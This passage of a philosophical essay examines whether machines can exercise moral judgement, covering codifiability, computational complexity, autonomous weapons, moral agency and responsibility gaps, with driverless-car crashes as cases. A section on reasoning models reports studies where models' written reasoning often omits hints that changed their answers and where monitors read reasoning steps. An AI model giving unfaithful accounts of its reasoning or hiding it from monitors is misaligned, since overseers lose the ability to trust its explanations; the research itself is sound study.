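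Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, argues that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles at all, because a feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another. For example, a passenger's enjoyment is normally a reason to drive in the way she likes, but if she enjoys frightening pedestrians, her enjoyment makes the driving worse. A cost function with a fixed weight on enjoyment would get one of these cases wrong. An engineer could add a rule that enjoyment counts only when what the passenger enjoys is harmless, but a particularist will expect exceptions to that rule too.

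Even philosophers who accept general principles often say that people need judgement to apply them. Hooker and Kim's alternative to ethicists' intuitions shows why. They adapt Kant's test, under which an action is wrong if the reasons for it would no longer hold once everyone with the same reasons acted that way. Suppose an ambulance driver who is late for a meeting with his boss turns on the siren to get through traffic. If his reason is that he is late for this kind of meeting, he passes the test, because such meetings are rare and the city would hardly notice. If his reason is that he badly wants to be on time, he fails, because the city would crack down if every ambulance driver did the same. Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is true of his reasoning, which seems right. But someone must use judgement to identify that description before applying the test.

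In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned these doubts into an argument against autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions sets it out as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

They add that war requires moral judgement from those who fight it, so nobody should send such weapons to fight. They don't commit to a view of what moral judgement needs in place of rules. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to revise principles and particular verdicts in light of each other. They think a programmed machine can have none of these.

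Purves and his colleagues base the first premise partly on the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent decades criticising AI research. Dreyfus argued that a computer has to follow explicit instructions, and that no list of instructions can reproduce the unspoken, intuitive knowledge behind human decisions. If the argument is sound, better sensors and faster computers won't help, which is why Purves and his colleagues consider it stronger than objections to present technology.

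### Which moral problems are too hard to compute

Even a complete set of rules might take too long to apply. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how the work of solving a moral problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is tractable if the work grows moderately, for example in proportion to the number of options or its square. It is intractable if the work can grow much faster, as it does when each extra option doubles the number of combinations to check. The table gives some of Stenseke's results, including several he takes from Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel's research on plans. The intractability results rest partly on an unproven assumption that most computer scientists accept.

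| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of several actions with known outcomes | Tractable |
| Check a plan for actions that are wrong in themselves | Tractable |
| Check that a plan causes no avoidable harm | Intractable |
| Check that no other plan has a better outcome | Intractable |
| Calculate probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes | Intractable, even approximately |
| Find the best policy when the agent sees only part of the situation | Intractable over a limited time, impossible in general over an unlimited one |

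Much of the difficulty comes from the number of ways actions can be combined. With four possible actions, each used at most once, there are 64 possible plans if order matters. With ten actions, there are nearly 10 million. With 20, a computer checking a billion plans a second would need about 210 years to check them all.

Checking for harm is hard for a similar reason. Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm rule rejects a plan if leaving out one or more of its steps would have prevented a harm that results. Their checker may therefore have to test every combination of steps that could be left out, and a 20-step plan has about a million. A rule against actions that are wrong in themselves is easier to check, because each step only has to be examined once.

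Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which seems right. His results are less discouraging for machines that only have to be good, because the results concern the worst case, and he notes that intractable problems can be manageable when they are small. A car that compares a limited set of paths over the next two seconds is doing the easiest task in the table, but it does so by ignoring everything that happens later. Human drivers have computational limits too, so they can't find the perfect plan either.

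Stenseke's results also don't support McDowell or Dancy, because he assumes that someone has already stated the problem precisely and given every outcome a value, which they say nobody can do. His results would matter even if McDowell and Dancy were wrong.

Simple rules avoid most of the calculation, but Stenseke points out that a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" is fast only because it assumes that the software has recognised X correctly and that Y is the right response every time X occurs. Cruise's rule for side impacts failed in San Francisco because the software had misclassified the crash.

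### How complete do the rules need to be?

The second premise of the argument against autonomous weapons may be false. *Philosophical Disquisitions* finds it plausible but too uncertain to support a ban. People learn moral judgement from a limited number of examples and then agree about many new cases, which would be surprising if there were no pattern to learn. A particularist can reply that the pattern exists but is too complicated to state. This reply is fair, but it implies that a trained human brain, which is finite, can follow the pattern.

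Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, argues that machines need general principles because people must be able to predict what they will do. He favours consequentialism because it always produces an answer. In his example, two driverless cars communicate, and the car with one occupant drives off the road to make room for the car with five. Predictability is a good reason to want rules, but it doesn't show that a particular rule is correct. Hübner and White, who object to pulling uninvolved people into a crash, could predict what the single-occupant car would do and still think it wrong.

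A narrow task may need only a few rules. A car never has to decide whether to break a promise or forgive a friend. Anderson and Anderson expect ethicists to agree about most of what such machines will do, and they would keep machines from making decisions on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid those decisions, since refusing to choose is also a choice. Software built for a narrow task also needs some way to detect cases that fall outside it.

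Rules can also be good enough without being complete. *Philosophical Disquisitions* imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and picks an inappropriate target 20 percent of the time, and a machine that lacks such judgement but picks one only 5 percent of the time. The soldier's better judgement would be hard to accept as a justification for the extra deaths. Purves and his colleagues accept some of this argument, but their main reply is a separate objection that the machine would not be acting for the right reasons.

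The law already works with incomplete rules. Stenseke notes that legislators often leave laws vague on purpose so that courts can interpret them as new cases arise. No court can interpret a car's rules in the last second before a crash, but its makers can revise them afterwards, as Uber and Cruise both did. The comparison with the soldier wrongly assumes that people always agree on which targets are inappropriate. They agree about a hospital full of patients, but not about a close case of proportionality, where an error rate of 5 percent would have no clear meaning.

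### Can a machine learn what nobody can state?

*Philosophical Disquisitions* also disputes the first premise. A system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to give it moral principles, so the failure to write them down may not matter. Dreyfus was right that people can't put much of their expertise into rules, but software has since learned, without being given such rules, to play the board game Go better than any human.

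"Codifiable" can mean two things in the argument. If it means that people can state the principles, the first premise is false, because a neural network can learn to sort cases that its designers couldn't describe in rules. If it means only that some finite procedure gives the right answers, the first premise is true of any computer, but the second loses its support, because McDowell and Dancy argue about principles that people could write down and apply, and the millions of numbers inside a neural network aren't principles of that kind. The argument therefore fails to show that machines can't reach correct moral verdicts.

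Learning moves part of the problem to the training labels, since someone has to say which verdicts are correct. But McDowell's good judge could provide these labels without being able to state a complete rule, because a label only requires saying what is right in a particular case. Finding good judges is harder. The Ethical Decision Head relied on two raters who had never studied ethics, and Hooker and Kim would not trust experts' judgments either.

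Labels also depend on how the software describes each case. Suppose a judge blames one pedestrian for crossing against a red light and excuses another who is running from an attacker. If the record shows only that both crossed illegally, the software receives identical cases with opposite labels. Anderson and Anderson's program treats this as a contradiction, which the ethicist must resolve by adding a feature or a finer scale. An ordinary neural network would tend to produce an output between the two labels without flagging the conflict.

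A learned system is also harder to check. Dennis and colleagues had a written policy, so they could prove that their agent followed it. Engineers can constrain a learned system with a few written prohibitions, as the ethical governor does with a program that proposes attacks, and verify that the system never breaks them. For everything else, they have to compare its answers with those of people with good judgment on a sample of cases, and the sample would miss the cases McDowell had in mind because nobody would have thought to include them.

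## Whether applying a criterion is deliberating

Many philosophers would deny that a machine deliberates even if it picked the right action every time, including in cases nobody had thought to test. Deliberating, in this sense, means weighing considerations as reasons and asking whether one's criteria are the right ones for the case. These philosophers disagree about what the machine lacks. Some say it can't question its criteria. Others say that it doesn't act for reasons, that nothing is at stake for it, or that it can't answer for what it did. Critics often raise these objections together, but a reply to one can fail to address the others.

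### Questioning the criteria

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Deciding means working out an answer by a procedure, so a computer can do it. Choosing takes judgement, and one thing people choose is which procedure to use. In the overtaking example, the planner decides to cross the centre line because that option has the lowest total, but engineers chose to count danger, road markings and delay. Weizenbaum thought people should keep some tasks, such as a judge's, away from computers even if computers could perform them.

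The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning" and accepts that they may do it far better than people. Judgement, in his sense, also requires checking one's picture of the world against the world itself and caring whether the picture is right.

In Tempe, Uber's software kept changing its label for the woman. A driver who couldn't tell what was ahead would probably have slowed down, because uncertainty is itself a warning. An engineer could program the car to slow whenever its labels keep changing. Smith could answer that the software would apply this new rule without questioning it, just as it applied the old one. That is true, but people also leave some assumptions unquestioned. A driver who has never encountered black ice, for example, doesn't question whether her tyres will grip.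 The ability to question one's criteria seems to come in degrees, and a machine could have some of it.

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons say a machine could never have phronesis, or practical wisdom, which includes knowing when to break a rule and what to do instead. They accept for the sake of argument that software trained on many good decisions might behave like a nice teenager, who means well and has sound habits. But someone deciding whether to tell a hurtful truth has to weigh honesty against kindness, and think about trust among a wider group over time. Groff and Symons say a machine could give those values only arbitrary weights.

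They add that people would hesitate to let a human with a teenager's moral ability make high-risk decisions in combat or medicine. The comparison is less damaging for ordinary driving, since many countries license drivers at 17. Their claim that no program could ever do better depends heavily on their definition of phronesis as a power that no program can reproduce. Their main example of a machine is a 2022 DeepMind chatbot that followed 19 rules but couldn't settle conflicts between them. Newer models write long discussions of such conflicts, so it is important to know whether the discussions affect what the models do.

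### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument against autonomous weapons, which doesn't depend on codifiability. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who makes life-and-death decisions in war ought to act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires an attitude, such as believing that something counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
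4. Therefore, an autonomous weapon never kills for the right reasons, which is a reason against deploying it.

The first premise extends a traditional principle of just war theory, which holds that a state going to war must have the right intention. Purves and his colleagues apply the principle to each soldier's decision to kill and defend this by imagining two soldiers.

One soldier is a racist who longs to murder people of a certain ethnicity. His country comes under attack from a state where most people belong to that ethnicity, so he joins the army and kills many enemy soldiers. He obeys every rule about civilians and proportionality, but he kills out of hatred. The other soldier is a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in killing, but he never sees the harm an act would do to someone as a reason against it. He too obeys the rules, because he likes following orders. Purves and his colleagues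 expect most people to object to deploying either man, and they think an autonomous weapon is morally like the sociopath.

The sociopathic soldier may trouble people for the simpler reason that only his superiors' good orders keep him in check. According to Arandjelović's *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, the philosopher Susanne Burri makes this point in reply, and contrasts him with the machine in the argument, which is assumed never to go wrong. Burri is right about the imagined machine, but a real weapon with an ethical governor would follow whatever rules its owners loaded, so it has the same weakness as the soldier.

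In *Deploying Racist Soldiers*, Wood (2018) argues that Purves and his colleagues confuse what makes an agent good with what makes an act good. In his view, reasons matter in war only because they affect how people behave. The racist soldier is a bad man and risky to deploy, but if he shoots only people whom a decent soldier would also have shot, his acts are no worse than the decent soldier's.

Purves and his colleagues answer this with an example that Dombrovszki discusses in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. The example suggests that a bad reason can spoil an act, which supports the argument about the racist. It gives less support to the case against machines, because a vending machine that dispenses flowers is neither generous nor spiteful,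 and Mary has no complaint against it.

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, goes further, arguing that having no reason is better than having a wrong one. Real soldiers will probably act for the right reasons, but some will act from hatred or revenge, and a machine can't. Young concludes that reasons alone favour human troops only if the troops are ideal. This seems right about hatred, but counting only bad motives leaves out pity, which Sharkey says machines also lack.

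### How much the objection weighs

Purves and his colleagues claim to have found a strong reason against autonomous weapons that always applies but that better results could outweigh, so they don't call for an absolute ban. They don't say how much better the results would have to be. If human soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians and machines nine, we can't tell from their argument whether saving one life is enough to outweigh the reason against using the machines.

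They apply it to landmines. A "smart" mine that could tell soldiers from children would choose whom to kill, but not for the right reasons, so it would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine. They accept that the smart mine might still be better overall. Even so, an objection that arises only because the mine can spare children is hard to take very seriously.

The argument also seems to apply to driverless cars, which Purves and his colleagues would prefer to allow. They point out that cars are built for peaceful transport and rarely face lethal choices, whereas weapons are built to make them. Dombrovszki replies that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets in a just war, so a fair count would include only wrongful deaths, and that nobody has said how many lethal decisions are too many. A car's planner also shifts small risks of death between people whenever it overtakes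 or turns, so it makes life-and-death decisions even on ordinary trips. Purves and his colleagues acknowledge that their distinction may fail. If it does, they would hold cars to the same high standard as weapons, and they think it plausible that no autonomous system could meet it.

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a later paper by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, raises an objection that applies only to weapons. It argues that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life, and that nobody can pass that permission on to a machine. The objection doesn't extend to cars, since pedestrians never gave anyone permission to hit them. But soldiers don't usually agree to such terms explicitly when they enlist, so the argument needs an account of why a tacit agreement would exclude a careful machine.

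### Having something at stake

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imagined creature that behaves just like a person but feels nothing. Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms are moral zombies and therefore can't be moral agents. In her view, understanding what it means to hurt someone requires having felt pain. A being that feels nothing can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons. Its "values" would be items on a list, each with a number for its importance, and this description fits the Munich planner's weights.

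The step from feeling to understanding is open to doubt, because a few people are born unable to feel physical pain and can still learn that it is wrong to burn somebody. Véliz could reply that the fear and grief they do feel are enough. Her argument would then need only the claim that a moral agent must have felt something, which is easier to defend.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because people can tell which non-human beings are moral agents without knowing which of them are conscious. This doesn't quite follow, since people could tell gold from brass long before anyone knew what makes gold different. Gudmunsen considers a similar objection, that a condition may be real but hard to check, and argues that it fails for non-humans.

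Gudmunsen himself requires a moral agent to respond to moral reasons and to be autonomous enough to be responsible. Present machines can't meet both conditions, because a machine that reliably gives good answers usually does so by deferring to its designers. He suggests that artificial organisms might evolve a morality of their own, but few people would want to ride in a car that had developed its own values. MacIntosh (2017) similarly holds that some parts of morality are open only to robots that set their own ends and care about them. If Gudmunsen and MacIntosh are right, engineers have good reason to leave out the features that would make a machine a moral agent.

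In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Robert Sparrow argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. A machine might name the right option for a woman deciding whether doctors should stop treating her unconscious father, but she would still have to make the decision her own. Advice from someone who had sat at a similar bedside would also have a force that the machine's couldn't. This argument is persuasive for the choices a patient's family faces, but it matters much less for a car, because a rule for every vehicle on the road ought to be impersonal.

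International lawyers have a version of the same dispute. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges objections that depend on machines not being human, such as the claim that a fighter must be able to suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that critics needn't idealise people. The law of war was designed around human capacities and limits, and a machine has no conception of the horror of a violent death. That is a good reason to doubt that machines will apply laws written for people correctly, but it isn't an objection to a hypothetical machine that always does.

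### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 to drop the requirement of a mind. For them, a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state and can adapt the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm. According to Letras Libres (2023), they call this "mind-less morality", and it separates full moral responsibility from accountability, which such an agent can have without free will or consciousness. In practice, people would repair, disconnect or delete the agent. Cruise did something similar when it recalled its cars.

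This is a sensible way to deal with dangerous machines, but it settles the dispute mostly by changing what "moral agent" means. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* describes the usual standard as higher, requiring a moral agent to be able not only to discern moral reasons but also to reflect on its attitudes and change or endorse them. It notes that no country holds dogs legally accountable the way it does people.

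Other philosophers keep the ordinary standard of acting for reasons but say that machines can meet it. Arandjelović treats a reason as knowledge, represented somehow, that moves an agent to act. He thinks it makes no difference whether the knowledge is in the connections between brain cells or in the numbers of an artificial network. By that standard, if a car brakes for a child but would not have braked for a plastic bag, it brakes because of the child.

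Deliberating seems to require more than applying a criterion, since a thermostat responds to the temperature of a room without caring whether anybody is cold. Evans and colleagues make this point with an imaginary coffee machine that hands out free coffee by a hidden calculation and turns out to serve young men but never old women. It has no concept of age or sex, yet people would rightly object to what it does and change its program. The machine's behaviour can therefore be unjust, and by the same logic fair, without the machine having any moral understanding.

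People don't always deliberate either. A driver who sees a child run into the road has about a second to react and brakes before she has time to think, but she still brakes for a reason. So a car can't be faulted for not deliberating during the emergency itself. A critic can reply that the driver's reflex comes from years of caring about not hitting people, and that she can ask herself afterwards whether she did the right thing. The comparison works best for emergencies on the road, and it doesn't excuse a lack of deliberation when there is time for it, as when a surgeon and a patient decide whether to operate.

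### Whether the designers already deliberated

If people act well on reflexes they formed earlier, perhaps a machine can act well on decisions that its designers and legislators made earlier. Michael Robillard defends a view of this kind in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. He argues that an autonomous weapon is either a human institution in physical form or a genuine agent, and that critics wrongly imagine something in between, which makes real decisions but bears no responsibility for them. He thinks the weapons people are discussing are human institutions. As he puts it in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), there are "no killer robots, just us".

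The reply works well when people have already decided about the kind of case that arises, as with the simulated drone that accepted deaths in a taxi. It can also cover cases nobody pictured. German legislators didn't imagine every possible crash when they banned weighing lives by personal characteristics, but a car that ignores a victim's age in an unforeseen crash still carries out their choice. Laws for people also apply to cases that legislators didn't foresee.

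The Cruise crash is a harder case. The engineers had decided that a car should pull over after a side impact, but nobody had decided that it should do so with a woman underneath, and any of the engineers would have said no if asked. A human driver who knew she was there would have seen at once that the rule made no sense, but the car followed it. Neither the car nor the people who programmed it had deliberated about this situation.

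The Ethical Decision Head, the network that learned from two raters, fits the reply even less. It never swerved left, though no designer or rater had chosen that. Its makers would arguably still be responsible for putting it in a car, and this is probably the best form of Robillard's view. But people can be responsible for a machine's behaviour without having deliberated about it, and for cases that nobody foresaw, the reply establishes only that they are responsible.

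### Models that write out their reasons

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of steps before they answer. Unlike the cost function, they seem able to question a rule. Asked about the Cruise crash, such a model can explain why the rule exists and why it shouldn't apply when someone is under the car. That weakens the complaint that machines can't question their criteria, provided the written reasons actually produce the choice.

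In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. In cases where the hint switched the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

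Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a more encouraging result the same year. They distinguished between reasoning a model needs to reach an answer and reasoning it writes to justify an answer it could have reached anyway. When a task was hard enough to require written steps, the models struggled to hide what they were doing from a program that read those steps.

Most crash dilemmas probably take no long calculation. A model could choose between two groups of pedestrians first and compose a justification afterwards. Working out the risks of converting to open surgery for a particular patient may require the written steps. Takemoto found that models that reason at length come closer to human verdicts, but this doesn't establish whether the written reasons produced the models' verdicts.

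A better test is to change something the stated reasons never mention and see whether the choice changes. Oh and Demberg did nearly this when they relabelled the options, and a small model's preferences reversed. If that model had also written a paragraph about the victims' ages, the paragraph would have been a false account of its choice, even if the ethical reasoning in it was good.

People would fail some of these tests too. In a 2005 Swedish experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. So an unreliable account of someone's reasons isn't enough to show that they didn't act for reasons. Unreliable accounts are still a practical problem for anyone who wants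 to approve a machine's plan by reading its explanation.

Experts disagree about whether language models decide anything. In uniaktuell's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), an interview in the University of Bern's magazine, the computer scientist Sebastiano Panichella says one could argue that they do, because they have passed the Turing test several times. The philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss replies that a language model behaves exactly as people trained it to and has no opinions or desires. Passing for a person in conversation is weak evidence of deliberation. But it is too strong to say that a model behaves exactly as people trained it to, because the Ethical Decision Head showed that training can produce behaviour that none of the trainers wanted.

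### Who answers for the harm

When a person does something terrible, others can demand an explanation and punish them if it isn't good enough. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't fully predict or control what the machines will do. Sparrow applied the idea to war in 2007. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* quotes his example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender.

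Sparrow considers whom to blame. He argues that the programmers couldn't foresee what the system would learn, and the commander couldn't control what it did after launch. The machine can't suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for each death, and he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

One answer is that releasing an unpredictable weapon is itself reckless. Burri gives the example of a programmer who hides that the software is unpredictable. Arandjelović objects that this programmer did foresee the danger, so the example does not address Sparrow's case. But Sparrow's case may be rarer than it seems. A commander who knows that a weapon sometimes does terrible things nobody can predict in detail has foreseen enough to be at fault for using it near people who might surrender. Schieman likewise argues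 in *The Soldier's Share* that the existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame.

A responsibility gap does remain if everyone took proper care and the weapon had an excellent record. Yet people already accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame, such as those caused when a well-maintained brake fails. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, not who is responsible. On that view, a weapon that lowered the danger to soldiers by raising it for civilians would be wrong even if a general was ready to take the blame.

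Dombrovszki points out that driverless cars raise the same problem, and that scholars treat it as something to solve in cars but as grounds for a ban in war. Purves and his colleagues notice a matching "merit gap", since there would also be nobody to praise when a machine did something admirable. Hardly anyone worries about that gap, which suggests much of the concern is about having someone to punish.

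*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* addresses that concern by proposing robots with "machine guilt", an internal state that records that the robot did wrong and how badly, and makes it revise its behaviour when people blame it. People may be readier to blame robots than Sparrow assumes. In one experiment, a robot called Robovie, which researchers were secretly controlling, wrongly told people they had lost a game, and 65 percent of them held it at least partly accountable. But a relative of someone the aircraft bombed would probably see little difference between punishing it through machine guilt and updating its software.

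The more common danger may be that blame falls on the wrong person. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) holds that people are blameworthy only if they knew the situation, could intervene and acted freely. A "cooked" soldier is sane and decent but is left to take the blame for a confusing system's failures. The Tempe crash comes close to this. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault for being distracted, but she hadn't programmed the car's emergency rules.

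The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility can also be forward-looking, concerning what each person ought to do. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes this kind of responsibility for autonomous weapons. Before an operation, commanders would issue "advance control directives" that settle how the weapon may act, so that someone knew the limits and accepted them. Zając's price tags could be part of such a directive. For a car, a named engineer could sign off on the weights and on the rule for what to do after a collision. No one at Cruise would have learned from a signature that a woman was under the car, but an engineer who had to sign the rule would have had a strong reason to ask what happens if someone is.
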